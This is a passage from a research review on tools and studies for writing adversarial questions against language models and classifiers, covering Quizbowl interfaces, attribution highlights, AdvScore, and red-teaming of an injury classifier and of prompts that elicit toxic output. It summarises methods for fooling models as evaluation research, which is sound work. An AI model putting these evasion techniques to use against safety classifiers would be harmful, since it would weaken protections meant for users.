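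*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of difficult expert-written questions, screened each question against a panel of models rather than relying on transfer from a single target. The panel included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question could be submitted only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could be submitted even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. When the panel's models were later run on the finished collection, they still got a few questions right, partly because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

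## Can a writing tool show several models at once instead of choosing one?

A writer who sees only a recurrent network's output can't tell whether a retrieval system would still answer the question correctly, so the obvious remedy is to show the output of both. Three tools that came after the original Quizbowl interface use more than one model or have the writer compete against more than one kind of opponent.

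*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which people write claims to fool other players while a retriever responds to their drafts. Sung and colleagues built a tool for their spring 2023 contest, whose questions became the AdvQA collection. Liu (2024), in *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing*, combined features of the original interface and the *Fool Me Twice* game, and used different models for different tasks.

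| Tool | What the writer sees | Models | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool Me Twice | Passages that match the claim, with shared words marked | TF-IDF | Discourages claims that reuse the source's words |
| AdvQA | Retrieved sentences, several answers, highlighted words | TF-IDF, DPR, a RoBERTa reader, DistilBERT, T5 | Fast enough to use live, and fairly strong for early 2023 |
| Liu's tool | Guesses, buzz position, similar old questions, difficulty rating and other advice | TF-IDF and BERT | TF-IDF for speed, BERT for accuracy |

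### Fool Me Twice: a retriever and a human opponent

The players were Google employees. Each received a random Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false claim about it, and marked one or two passages that proved or disproved it. As they typed, a TF-IDF retriever listed the passages it would select and highlighted the words they shared with the claim. Players were instructed to keep the passages they had marked away from the top of the list.

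Other players then saw two claims and had to pick the false one. A voter could earn up to 120 points, losing one for each second and 30 for each clue. If the voter chose correctly, the author received the points the voter had lost. For example, a voter who used two clues and 20 seconds would keep 40 points and leave 80 for the author. If the voter chose wrongly, neither of them got any of these points. Authors therefore earned the most from claims that voters could solve, but only slowly.

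The claims were much harder for TF-IDF, the retriever shown to the writers, than for DPR, a dense retriever they never saw. TF-IDF found 21% of the relevant passages in its first five results, compared with 44% for FEVER, an older collection of claims. DPR found 43%, compared with 50% for FEVER. The two collections also differ in other ways, since FEVER's crowdworkers often just edited the first line of an article. But the pattern is what one would expect if the writers had mainly learned to avoid words that appear in the relevant passages, which is a good reason to show them a dense retriever as well.

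Some writers went beyond hiding the evidence and sent the retriever to the wrong passage. One claim said that "Prince Hal" became a top executive after leaving baseball. The retriever returned text about Hal Newhouser's nickname and investments instead of the sentence about his job at a bank. Eisenschlos and colleagues found this tactic in 16% of a sample of 50 claims that both people and models got wrong. A list of retrieved passages helps writers use this tactic because they can see when the wrong passage ranks first.

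### AdvQA: missing evidence and misread evidence

In the AdvQA tool, the writer chose a Wikipedia page whose title would be the answer and wrote a short question with the page in view. TF-IDF and DPR each searched for relevant sentences, and a reader model based on RoBERTa sorted the results and extracted an answer. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, also took its answer from retrieved text, while T5 answered without retrieved text. The tool also highlighted the words most likely to change a prediction if altered, such as "company" in a question about Apple.

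With both the sentences and the answers on the screen, a writer can often work out where the system went wrong.

| Is the decisive sentence in the list? | Reader's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Wrong | Retrieval failure: the system never found the fact |
| Yes | Wrong | Reading failure: it found the fact but didn't use it correctly |
| Yes | Right | The clue needs rewriting |
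| No | Right | A looser association was enough |

*How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) gives an example of the difference. A question asked which actor had defended his wife with a "slap that was heard around the world". DPR found a sentence about Will Smith at the 2022 Academy Awards and answered correctly. ChatGPT answered "Brad Pitt" and invented an incident to support it. It changed its answer to Will Smith when given the retrieved text, so it had lacked the fact but could find the answer in the text.

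The other question asked for a surrealist painting inspired by melting cheese. The correct answer was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*. DPR failed at retrieval, returning a passage about Georges Seurat's interest in theories of colour, and answered with one of Seurat's paintings. TF-IDF gave the right painting, but its evidence was a sentence about a fly sitting on a watch. A writer who saw only TF-IDF's answer might have tried to disguise the mention of cheese, which had nothing to do with the match.

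A tool could run the same test with one click, by giving the reader model the decisive passage and checking whether its answer changes. This matters because a question that stumps the system only because a fact is missing may stop doing so once the fact is added to the database. DPR's database in the AdvQA tool covered only 1,000 popular Wikipedia pages, so some questions that seemed to fool it through their wording may have succeeded only because the database lacked the relevant information.

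It is less clear how much the second retriever helped writers. Sung and colleagues gave each retriever's evidence to ChatGPT and scored it one point if ChatGPT found it helpful and answered correctly, and two if ChatGPT found it helpful but answered wrongly. DPR's evidence averaged 0.32 points and TF-IDF's averaged 0.22. But a higher average could come from more correct answers or more wrong ones, and the test did not involve people using the evidence to revise questions.

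### Liu's ten questions

Liu's tool contains several models, but only the TF-IDF retriever answers the draft question. It supplies the guesses and the buzz position, while a similar search finds related questions in a database of more than 100,000. BERT-based models suggest neglected topics and classify the question as high-school or college level when the writer submits it.

Liu, a high-school student, tested the tool on ten questions of his own. The retriever had the right answer by the end of each one, but in most cases the point where it first answered correctly moved later as he typed. In a question about aldehydes, a family of chemical compounds, it first answered correctly at "Fehling's solution", a laboratory test. Once Liu had typed the rest, the tool placed the buzz at the end, after the giveaway formula "-CHO".

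The tool reanalysed the whole text after each addition and kept an earlier position only if confidence in the guess had been high enough. An opponent in a real match hears the words in order, so it could still have answered at "Fehling's solution". The display made the question look harder than it was, and a writer who trusted it might have left an easy clue in the middle.

The extra panels also caused problems. One marked the names of countries that seldom appear in questions, but it matched letters inside other words, finding Oman in "Roman" and "woman" and Mali in "formalized". Only one of its four marks, on Paraguay, was correct. These marks appeared in the same text as highlights for the system's evidence and for words that are hard to pronounce. Writers can switch panels off, but they first have to work out which ones are worth using.

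The difficulty classifier rated all ten questions as high-school level, although Liu had deliberately included college-level clues. He doubted the rating partly because the retriever had buzzed correctly before the final giveaway on only four questions. The retriever's performance is weak evidence against the rating, because a clue can be hard for a retriever and easy for a student. A tool that shows both signals needs to make clear that the retriever's buzzes reflect difficulty for machines, while the classifier's rating is about difficulty for people.

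### The wait for an answer

A live display has to respond before the writer loses patience, and stronger models are usually slower. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) shows the question-answering leaderboard from Dynabench, a website where people write examples against live models. The best model scored 83 and processed 2.3 examples a second, while the older BiDAF scored 53 and processed 10.7. The more accurate model wasn't always slower. DeBERTa slightly outscored the standard version of ELECTRA while running nearly twice as fast and using about a quarter of the memory.

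Showing buzz positions takes more computation, because each model has to answer after every new portion of the question. QANTA's 2026 leaderboard uses up to about 20 portions per question. At the Dynabench speeds, 20 answers would take BiDAF about two seconds and the best model nearly nine. Timings would differ for Quizbowl questions, but a tool that showed four language models would need about 80 answers to refresh the whole display. After an edit near the end of the question, the tool could reuse the answers for the earlier portions, but an edit to the opening sentence would require computing all of them again.

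The AdvQA tool left out ChatGPT because it responded too slowly. Writers learned from a leaderboard whether they had beaten ChatGPT, but only after finishing their questions. This kept the writing quick, but the strongest model's response came too late to guide edits.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to save time and space, which is to provide attributions only when writers ask for them. The Dynabench site showed predictions immediately, and writers could use an "inspect model" function to calculate integrated gradients for each word or word fragment. By 2022, according to Thrush and colleagues, the site had collected 559,229 examples from 5,595 crowdworkers. These figures don't show how many crowdworkers looked at attributions before revising an example, so the collection can't be treated as the product of attribution-guided writing.

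### When the models disagree

A tool with several models also needs a rule for when the writer has succeeded. *Humanity's Last Exam* required all its models to fail on short-answer questions. *WorldBench* (2026), a collection of questions about images, requires only that at least one of four leading models fail.

Far fewer drafts will fool every model than will fool at least one. Suppose four models each get 20% of drafts wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one will fail on 59% of the drafts, but all four will fail on only 0.16%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the gap would be smaller. For comparison, *Humanity's Last Exam* logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped its models and went to human reviewers.

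If a question only has to fool one model, writers may end up specialising in the weakest model's mistakes. If it has to fool all of them, a writer who has fooled three models and is close to fooling the fourth gets little encouragement. Showing each model's result separately would solve that problem, and showing the wrong answers would be even more useful. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a question about Clara Schumann to which AI systems confidently answered Franz Liszt or Frédéric Chopin. A writer who saw those guesses could tell that the clues suggested a composer of the right period but didn't identify her.

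The highlights are harder to combine. A word may be decisive for T5 but irrelevant to DPR, so an average of their scores might describe neither model. If the tool shows one set of highlights beside several answers, it should label which model they explain. Separate highlights for every model would be clearer, but five marked-up versions of a paragraph are a lot to read after each edit.

For a fourth round of sentence-pair questions, Kiela and colleagues combined two models with different architectures as the target, to avoid questions tailored too closely to one design. That seems a better use of a second model than adding a near copy of the first, but it makes any single explanation of the target's answer less informative.

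### Small models in place of strong ones

The AdvQA results show that a small model's failure may reveal little about a larger one's. Sung and colleagues found that 65% of the questions defeated both DPR and ChatGPT, and took this as a sign that questions aimed at retrieval also defeat ChatGPT. But DPR had failed on 97% of all the questions, as expected, since writers had revised them to defeat it. ChatGPT failed on 67% of the questions that DPR missed and on 66% overall, so a writer could infer almost nothing about how ChatGPT would do from DPR's failure.

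The small language models added little more. On the questions that both DPR and ChatGPT got wrong, T5 was right 4% of the time and DistilBERT was never right. The tool tagged wrong answers "Fooled This Machine", and once every weak model has that tag, the display can't help the writer improve the draft. The display may still have been useful earlier, when a retrieved sentence revealed an obvious clue.

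The gap has since widened. In *Can AI and People Play Nice*, an article in the University of Maryland's magazine, Terp, Jordan Boyd-Graber says that computers are now more accurate than skilled human players. A modern tool could still use a retriever to find familiar wording, as long as it relied on a current language model for the verdict.

### Tools built on current models

Recent tools have begun to show several models at once, though they mostly show answers. *WorldBench* has a button that runs a draft on four models, so the writer sees responses after requesting a test rather than after every keystroke. A separate button asks a model such as GPT-5 to list facts about the image, and another asks it to improve the question's wording. Rewording could undo the writer's work, since a clearer question may also be easier for the models, so the writer would need to run the test again after accepting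 the changes.

QANTA encouraged its 2025 writers to use an "AI-in-the-loop" interface. For 2026, it extended the contest to questions that mix text with images and asked writers to prefer its interface to ordinary slides because it let them test computer systems while drafting. The instructions describe a view of how those systems handle a question but don't mention highlights.

Some writers also use a chatbot as an editor. The *AI Question Writing Guide* from PACE, which runs a high-school Quizbowl championship, recommends Claude for checking facts, suggesting alternative answers and spotting clues in the wrong order. It warns that the error rate on all these tasks is still fairly high.

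## Do the interpretations help, or would the model's answers be enough?

Wallace and colleagues don't report a comparison group of writers who saw only the target model's guesses, so their evidence that the highlights help comes from edit logs and interviews. Writers who see only the guesses can still find out which words matter by deleting a word and seeing how the guesses change. It's unclear how much of that searching the highlights saved.

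Writers don't need interpretations to produce adversarial examples. The crowdworkers who wrote examples for ANLI and *Beat the AI* had the model's answers as their main feedback, and they still produced many examples that the models got wrong. Interpretations could nevertheless make the work faster, raise the share of drafts that succeed, or lead to better questions, and a few experiments provide evidence on each of these possible benefits.

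### Editing reviews with and without highlights

The closest published match to the missing comparison is *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), which gave crowdworkers hotel reviews that a classifier had labelled genuine or fake. Participants first guessed the label, then had three minutes to edit the review until the label changed. They could not alter what the review said about the stay, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent an unfriendly receptionist. Everyone, including the control groups, saw the classifier's label and confidence update as they worked.

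Arora and colleagues used two classifiers, a logistic regression and BERT. The logistic regression gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, much as a simple retrieval system adds up points, and its highlights showed those weights. BERT's highlights came from LIME, integrated gradients or the weights of a second logistic regression, trained to reproduce BERT's labels on 13,700 other reviews. One more group saw the highlights from this second regression and a list of the 20 words it associated most strongly with each label.

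Arora and colleagues randomly assigned 173 people to seven groups of about 25. Each person edited 20 training reviews with their group's display and 10 test reviews without it, alternating between two training reviews and one test review.

| Classifier | Display on the training reviews | Labels changed, training | Labels changed, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 8.2% | 15.0% |
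| Logistic regression | Its own word weights | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT | Weights of the imitation | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| BERT | Weights of the imitation and word lists | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Only the training column resembles using a writing tool, because people could see the highlights while they edited. Exact weights more than quadrupled the success rate against the logistic regression. Integrated gradients raised the rate against BERT by about nine percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 17. LIME made no difference.

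This is the best experimental support for the decision to start adversarial writing with a simple, readable system. It isn't conclusive, because redundant clues may also have made BERT harder to fool one edit at a time. But without highlights, people changed the logistic regression's label less often than BERT's, so it was not simply an easier target.

More surprisingly, the imitation's weights helped people more than integrated gradients computed on BERT itself, even though the imitation is a different model, which agreed with BERT on 88% of reviews. This may be because a word has the same weight in every review, so people can learn it, whereas its attribution changes with the surrounding text. The word lists helped further, probably because they showed people what to add, which highlights can't do. About one in five of the participants' insertions and deletions involved a listed word. A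 list of phrases that the model associates with other answers might have suggested the cone formula to the writer of the question about conic sections.

Most of the advantage disappeared when the display was removed. People who had practised with the logistic regression's weights changed 16% of its labels on the test reviews, compared with 15% for the control group. They also lowered its confidence by about three points more, a difference reported as significant at the 5% level in the paper's text but not in its table. Only the word lists had a clear lasting benefit for the number of labels changed. The loss hardly matters for a writing tool, which can keep the highlights on, but it suggests that people were following the highlights more than learning how the classifier worked. The explanations did not reliably improve people's guesses about the label in any group, and Arora and colleagues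 cite several earlier user studies in which attributions also failed to help people predict a model's output.

People also followed highlights that didn't help them. If participants had ignored the highlights, the top fifth of the highlighted words would have received about a fifth of the edits. With LIME, the method that didn't help, 67% of the first substitutions fell on those words, more than with any other method. Logs of writers changing highlighted words are therefore weak evidence that the highlights were useful, and such logs make up a large part of Wallace and colleagues' evidence.

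People can barely tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones (their accuracy is about 60%). Arora and colleagues chose this task partly for that reason, so that participants would have few ideas of their own about what the classifier was using. A Quizbowl writer, by contrast, already suspects that names and titles give answers away. Highlights add less for someone who starts with good guesses, so the gains in the table may be larger than a tournament writer would see.

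### Tools that combine highlights with suggestions

The model attacked most often in the next experiment is a classifier that judges whether a character is injured in the next sentence of a story. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained it for *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* and paid contractors to write sentences that described or revealed an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. In one successful attack on the first version, a character insists he is fine, a friend tells him to look at his hand, and the last line reveals that he has only one hand.

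Ziegler and colleagues built a tool to speed this up. It highlighted the words and word fragments for which the classifier's output had the steepest gradient. Clicking on a word opened a menu of plausible replacements from a language model, sorted by how far each would lower the injury score. Contractors could also insert suggested words, or ignore the suggestions and type their own words.

In a small experiment, Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time per success with and without the tool. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

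| Classifier under attack | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After training on earlier attacks | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The tool cut contractors' time by 35% against the baseline and 41% against the retrained classifier, and the intervals with and without the tool don't overlap in either case. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without it. This is fairly strong evidence that a good tool helps human adversaries.

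This is weak evidence about the highlights, because every contractor who had them also had the menu. The menu ran the classifier on actual replacements and put the most damaging one at the top, so a contractor could click through a sentence and find a good substitution without looking at the highlights. The highlights might have saved some clicks by showing where to start. They might also have misled people, because they showed the size of the gradient but not its direction, so a bright word could be one that was already lowering the score.

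In the first round of attacks, before the tool existed, contractors entered their own story excerpts. With the tool, they started from an excerpt that already contained an injury. If the timing experiment kept that arrangement, having a text to edit may also explain part of the time saved. Ziegler and colleagues listed the relative effectiveness of the different tools as a subject for future work.

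*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) describes an interface that does separate these features. Users can attack a classifier of film reviews or abusive comments in four ways: accept the output of an attack program, edit the text guided only by the model's prediction, choose from the program's suggested substitutes for up to five key words, or edit freely with live highlights. Comparing the second way with the fourth would isolate the effect of the highlights.

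One of their examples shows why the combination might work. A review contained the phrase "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". The program correctly found that changing "Blue" would flip the classifier's prediction from positive to negative, but its replacement, "disconsolate", made no sense. A person edited the same place to read "Pabst cheap beer", which makes sense and also flipped the prediction.

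In the pilot, editing with only the predictions had the lowest success rate of the four methods, and the users found attacks easier with the extra information. But the users were You and Lowd, who had built the interface, knew what they hoped to find, and produced all 532 examples themselves. They called the results preliminary and said that a full study was still to come. When Sung and colleagues explained the design of the AdvQA writing tool, they cited this pilot as a finding that collaboration between people and AI strengthens attacks, but two researchers' trial of their own software is too weak to support that claim.

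A higher success rate can also be misleading if the edits change the meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 crowdworkers attacked a film-review classifier in several stages. When they could write whatever they liked, with only the classifier's prediction for feedback, they fooled it 80% of the time. They then had to edit existing reviews by replacing single words, while preserving the meaning and grammar. Their success rate was 49%, even though the interface now included highlights, which they could switch off. The restriction on editing evidently mattered far more than any help from the highlights, but the study did not measure the highlights' separate effect.

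Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. Only 58% of the edits that fooled the classifier had kept the original sentiment, so about 28% of all attempts did both. Highlights may have made writers more likely to change the sentiment, because the words that most affect a good sentiment classifier are often the words that carry the sentiment, and replacing them can easily reverse the review. Quizbowl has a similar risk, since the most informative clue may be the one that makes the answer unique.

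### Attacks that researchers built from attributions

Attributions can also guide an attack that works on thousands of questions at once. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied three neural systems that answered questions about images, tables and paragraphs. They wrote the attacks themselves, so their results show what attributions can reveal to specialists, but not how much they help an ordinary writer.

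For the image system, they first computed integrated gradients for many questions, using an empty question as the baseline. The words that most often received the highest score were mostly generic ones, such as "what", "many", "there" and "how", while nouns often scored close to zero. For a picture of a building, the system correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were.

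Mudrakarta and colleagues then strung some of the generic words into phrases that add nothing to a question's meaning, such as "in not a lot of words", and put each phrase in front of every question. As a control, they did the same with phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me". Each combined figure below counts a question as correct only if the system answered it correctly with every phrase in the group.

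| Questions about | Original accuracy | With phrases of high-scoring words | With phrases of low-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 61.1% | 19.0% (three phrases) | 46.9% (three phrases) |
| Tables | 33.5% | 5.6% (two phrases) | 27.1% (two phrases) |

To answer a question about a table, the system turns the question into a short program of operations, such as "take the first row" or "find the maximum". The attributions showed which words triggered which operation. "Not", for instance, triggered "next", "last" and "min". Adding two more phrases built from such triggers reduced accuracy to 3.3%. Dropping common words like "a", "at" and "the" reduced it only to 28.5%.

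The control phrases make this better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone. Any unexpected words at the start of a question may disturb a network, but the words with high attributions disturbed it much more. Strange wording can't be the whole explanation. "In not a lot of words" may be a stranger way to begin a question than "tell me", but "what is the answer to" is ordinary, and it reduced accuracy the most of the three phrases in the image test, to 31.7%.

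The experiment didn't include a comparison with an attacker who saw only the model's answers. Such an attacker could have tried 50 harmless phrases on the image system, kept the three that lowered its accuracy most, and perhaps done as well. Attributions gave Mudrakarta and colleagues a short list of candidates and a reason the phrases worked, but the experiment doesn't show how much searching that saved.

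For questions about paragraphs, they went back to the distracting sentences of Jia and Liang and asked why some of them failed. They took 1,000 cases that the system had originally answered correctly, and the distractor led it to a wrong answer in 508 of them. Distractors failed more often when the program that wrote them had swapped out a noun or adjective to which the system had given a high attribution. These distractors succeeded in 37% of cases, compared with 60% for the rest.

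Restoring such a word made some failed attacks succeed. When the question was who was Count of Melfi, an added sentence about the mayor of Bracco did not fool the system, but one about the mayor of Melfi did. Mudrakarta and colleagues give only a handful of these repaired examples and no accuracy figures before and after repair, so for text the evidence is mainly the difference between 37% and 60%. That difference is a correlation, and a distractor that keeps the question's main nouns might be more distracting whatever the attributions were, because it resembles the question more closely.

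### Words from explanations and words from bad prompts

A more recent comparison deals with this kind of problem by drawing its control words from the same texts. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) looked for the words in a prompt that lead a language model to write something toxic. They ran each prompt 100 times and used a classifier to count the toxic outputs, then replaced words with underscores and ran the prompt another 100 times. A word, or a small set of words, counted as an explanation if hiding it brought the share of toxic outputs below 5%.

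To see whether such explanations would help someone find new failures, they made new prompts, each from five random words taken either from the prompts that had most often led to toxic output or from the explanations. GPT-4o-mini, not a person, turned the words into a prompt. They then ran the prompts on OLMo, a small open language model.

| Source of the prompt | Toxic outputs | Standard deviation |
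|---|---|---|
| Original collection of prompts | 0.6% | 7.7% |
| Five words from offending prompts | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| Five words from explanations | 3.0% | 15.7% |

Most of the increase came from simply using words from bad prompts, which requires only seeing the model's outputs. The explanations added 0.7 percentage points, and Goethals and colleagues give no significance test for this comparison. They generated 100 samples of each kind. If the standard deviations describe those samples, the standard error of the difference is about two points, three times the difference, so the result is compatible with a useful effect, no effect or a small harmful one.

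Another of their comparisons included randomly chosen sentences. They took long story prompts that led OLMo to write negative stories, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase a few sentences in each. Paraphrasing the sentences that the explanations had picked out lowered the average negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Random choice thus achieved nearly three quarters of the reduction, and without that comparison the explanations would have seemed responsible for all of it. The gap might widen with longer prompts, since here the random sentence was also part of the explanation in almost a third of cases.

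### Playing with the model instead of against it

The only randomised experiment with Quizbowl players tested the same kinds of display, but the players were cooperating with the system. Feng and Boyd-Graber gave each player a retrieval-based system as a teammate. Each question appeared word by word, and the system updated its output every four words. The player decided when to buzz and what to answer.

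The screen could show a list of guesses with scores, highlights in the question, or excerpts from the texts that the system had matched. Feng and Boyd-Graber switched each of these on or off at random for every question, which gave eight combinations, including an empty screen. They collected 160 new questions so that no player would have seen them before. They recruited 40 experts through an online forum and 40 novices from a crowdworking site. Removing people who had answered very few questions left 30 experts with 1,983 answers and 30 novices with 600. The experts competed against one another, while the novices played without opponents.

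A regression separated the effect of each display from the player's skill, the difficulty of the question and how early the player buzzed. Highlights were the most helpful single display for experts, and excerpts for novices. Only experts benefited further from seeing both together. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that reading an excerpt means looking away from the question, and that experts know when it is safe to look away.

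In a question about Thoreau's essay "Civil Disobedience", an excerpt mentioned his refusal to pay a poll tax and his opposition to the Mexican-American War. Three experts who saw it answered correctly before the halfway point, while the earliest correct answer without it came 72% of the way through the question. An excerpt could also lead people to reject a correct answer. The system correctly guessed Copernicus from a clue about the preface to one of his books, but the matching text said that the preface "was not actually by him". Three experts saw this, rejected the guess and gave other answers.

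Without any help, novices buzzed much later than experts. With the displays, they buzzed at about the same point as experts but were less accurate, because they accepted wrong guesses that experts dismissed.

These results don't carry over directly to adversarial writing. A player doesn't know the answer and uses the display to decide whether the system is right. The excerpt about Thoreau, for example, was valuable because it confirmed a guess. A writer has already chosen the answer and doesn't need that confirmation. The writer has to find the clue that gives the answer away and rephrase it, and the experiment didn't measure how well a display helps with that. It also measured the effects of single displays on screens that showed nothing else, whereas an adversarial writer always sees the system's guesses.

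The difference between the groups may also apply to question writers. Experts did best with a brief pointer, presumably because they could supply the rest from memory, and novices did best with text they could read. Experienced writers might likewise need only a mark on the stock clue, while beginners might need to see the old question to understand what made the clue stock. Writers who trust too much, as the novices did, would probably keep rewording whatever is highlighted after the changes have stopped having any effect. The writer of the question about Huey Long did something like this before giving up.

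### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of these studies compares people who write Quizbowl questions seeing only the model's answers with people who also see interpretations. Researchers could run that comparison using the existing tool with four versions of its screen, all showing the same target model's guesses, updated live.

| Version of the screen | What it adds to the guesses | What the comparison would show |
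|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Nothing | How far writers get by trial and error |
| Random highlights | Marks on words picked by chance | Against answers only: whether any marking changes how people write |
| Attributions | Marks on the words with the highest scores | Against random highlights: whether the scores carry useful information |
| Evidence | The matching stored questions, without marks | Against answers only: whether it helps to read the old wording |

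The random highlights are a placebo. People edit what a screen marks, as the hotel reviews showed, and a mark on any clue may prompt a writer to improve it. A convincing placebo would mark as many words as the real attributions do, and as many names. It would also have to keep each mark in place until the writer changed the word, because writers would soon notice that the highlights were random if they moved after every keystroke. A stricter control would highlight all names and titles. If the attributions did not help writers more than that rule, a tool would not need to compute them.

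Everyone has to write against the same model, or the comparison would mix the effect of the display with the effect of the model, as the original two rounds did. A retrieval system and a neural model that decides by its nearest neighbours can both supply attributions (the points for each word) and evidence. Running the experiment on each would show whether attributions are less useful for a neural network, as the hotel reviews suggest.

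Writers should all work from the same assigned list of answers, because some subjects are easier to disguise than others. Giving each writer all four screens in turn would cancel out differences in skill, but a writer who learned from the evidence that a clue was overused would still remember that after the evidence was removed. A safer design would have everyone first write a few questions while seeing only the model's answers, to measure ability, and then give each person one randomly chosen screen for the rest.

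A question should count as a success only if human players can answer it and editors accept it without knowing which display the writer saw. Otherwise, a display that encourages writers to ruin their clues would look best. The comparison should also account for time. In their main experiment, Ziegler and colleagues divided all the time contractors spent by the number of successes, which includes time spent on abandoned drafts. Testing the finished questions on models that no writer had seen would show whether one display leads to tricks that fool fewer models than another.

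The number of questions this takes depends on the size of the effect. If highlights raised the success rate from 8% to 37%, as the exact weights did for the hotel reviews, about 30 questions per screen would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they raised it from 40% to 50%, the same standard would require nearly 400 questions per screen, or almost 1,600 in all, while Wallace and colleagues collected 1,213 over two rounds. The number needed would be even higher because questions by the same writer tend to succeed or fail together.

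## How can one tell whether the questions are fair, hard and useful?

The easiest way to defeat a question-answering system is to ask it a bad question. Sung and colleagues, whose AdvQA tool showed writers several models at once, give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?" Atlanta and Tbilisi are both correct, so a writer who expects Tbilisi will defeat any model that answers Atlanta. An obscure clue or a factual error works just as well. Highlights don't show that a question is flawed, and the model's wrong guess looks like a success to the writer.

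Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong increases the share of flawed questions. Suppose that 5 of 100 drafts are flawed, and that the model gets all 5 wrong, along with 20 of the 95 sound ones. The finished collection then has 25 questions, and 20% of them are flawed, compared with 5% of the drafts.

There is some evidence that writing against a model produces more doubtful examples. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers wrote statements that either followed from a short paragraph or did not. Other workers labelled the statements without seeing the writers' labels, and the researchers discarded statements on which too few agreed. They discarded 30% of the statements written without a model, 35% of those written against a fixed model, and 37% of those written against a model retrained after every round.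 The difference is small, and part of it may come from workers who misjudged hard but sound statements.

### A test with human players

Wallace and colleagues used automatic filters to remove Quizbowl submissions that were vulgar, repeated or of unsuitable length. These filters can't detect ambiguous or mistaken clues, so the researchers also tested the questions on people. At an event for current and former college players, they mixed 60 adversarially written questions with 60 from a national high-school championship, taking the same number from each subject.

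| | Adversarially written | Championship | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89.7% | 84.2% | 0.16 |
| Share of the question left at the buzz | 41.6% | 28.3% | 0.0047 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of question were alike. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the earlier buzzes probably aren't. People therefore seem to have found the adversarial questions no harder than the championship ones, and perhaps a little easier. In the live matches, players ranging from casual to national level also had similar accuracy on both kinds of question.

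The test also limits how much of the models' drop in accuracy can be due to flawed questions. If every question received about the same number of answers, at most about six of the 60 can have been so flawed that nobody got them right. The same share of such questions in the whole collection would have lowered the deep averaging network's accuracy by about 5.6 percentage points, but it fell by 21.7.

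This estimate assumes that the 60 questions were typical. Wallace and colleagues expected the other questions to be about as difficult, because all of them had gone through the same submission process. A correct answer from a person also doesn't prove that the question was correct, because experienced players often work out what a writer meant. They probably would for the question that mistook the volume of a cone for its area.

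### Telling skill from luck

A success rate alone isn't enough to tell a hard question from a bad one. Sung and colleagues compare the question about Georgia's capital with "Who founded Tbilisi?" Half of a group might get each one right. But the people who can name the founder will mostly be those who do well on other questions too, while success on the Georgia question, which is ambiguous, depends on luck. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can detect this difference because it uses data on who answered correctly as well as how many did.

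The version that Sung and colleagues use gives each person or model a skill β, and each question a difficulty θ and a discrimination γ. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

A player whose skill equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and γ sets how quickly that chance changes with skill. Take a question of difficulty 0 and two players with skills of 1 and −1. If γ is 2, their chances are 88% and 12%. If γ is 0.1, they are 52% and 48%. A program estimates all these values together by finding the ones that best fit the recorded answers, which puts people and models on the same scale of skill.

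### How AdvScore works

Sung and colleagues built a measure called AdvScore on this model. It starts from the margin μ, the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. "Skilled" here means above average for its group, whether people or models. A positive margin means the question favours people.

A discount then lowers the score of questions on which experts disagree. Experts are people whose skill is at least one standard deviation above the human average, and their disagreement, δ, is the mean deviation of their chances of answering correctly.

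Finally, a bonus κ rewards questions that separate skilled from unskilled players. Sung and colleagues define it through Fisher information, γ²P(1 − P), which measures how much an answer reveals about the skill of someone whose chance of success is P. Adding this up over all levels of skill gives exactly γ, and the bonus comes to κ = 1 − e^(−γ). It is near 0 for a question decided by luck and near 1 for one decided by skill. The full formula is

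AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

A collection's score is the average of its questions' scores. Sung and colleagues scored four collections, using answers from people and ten models. They call the Quizbowl questions from Wallace and colleagues TrickMe. Bamboogle is a set of short two-step questions, such as "Who was the father of the father of psychoanalysis?"

| Collection | μ | δ | κ | Formula applied to the averages | Reported AdvScore |
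|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 / 1.08 × 1.93 ≈ 0.30 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.09 / 1.03 × 1.56 ≈ 0.14 | 0.13 |
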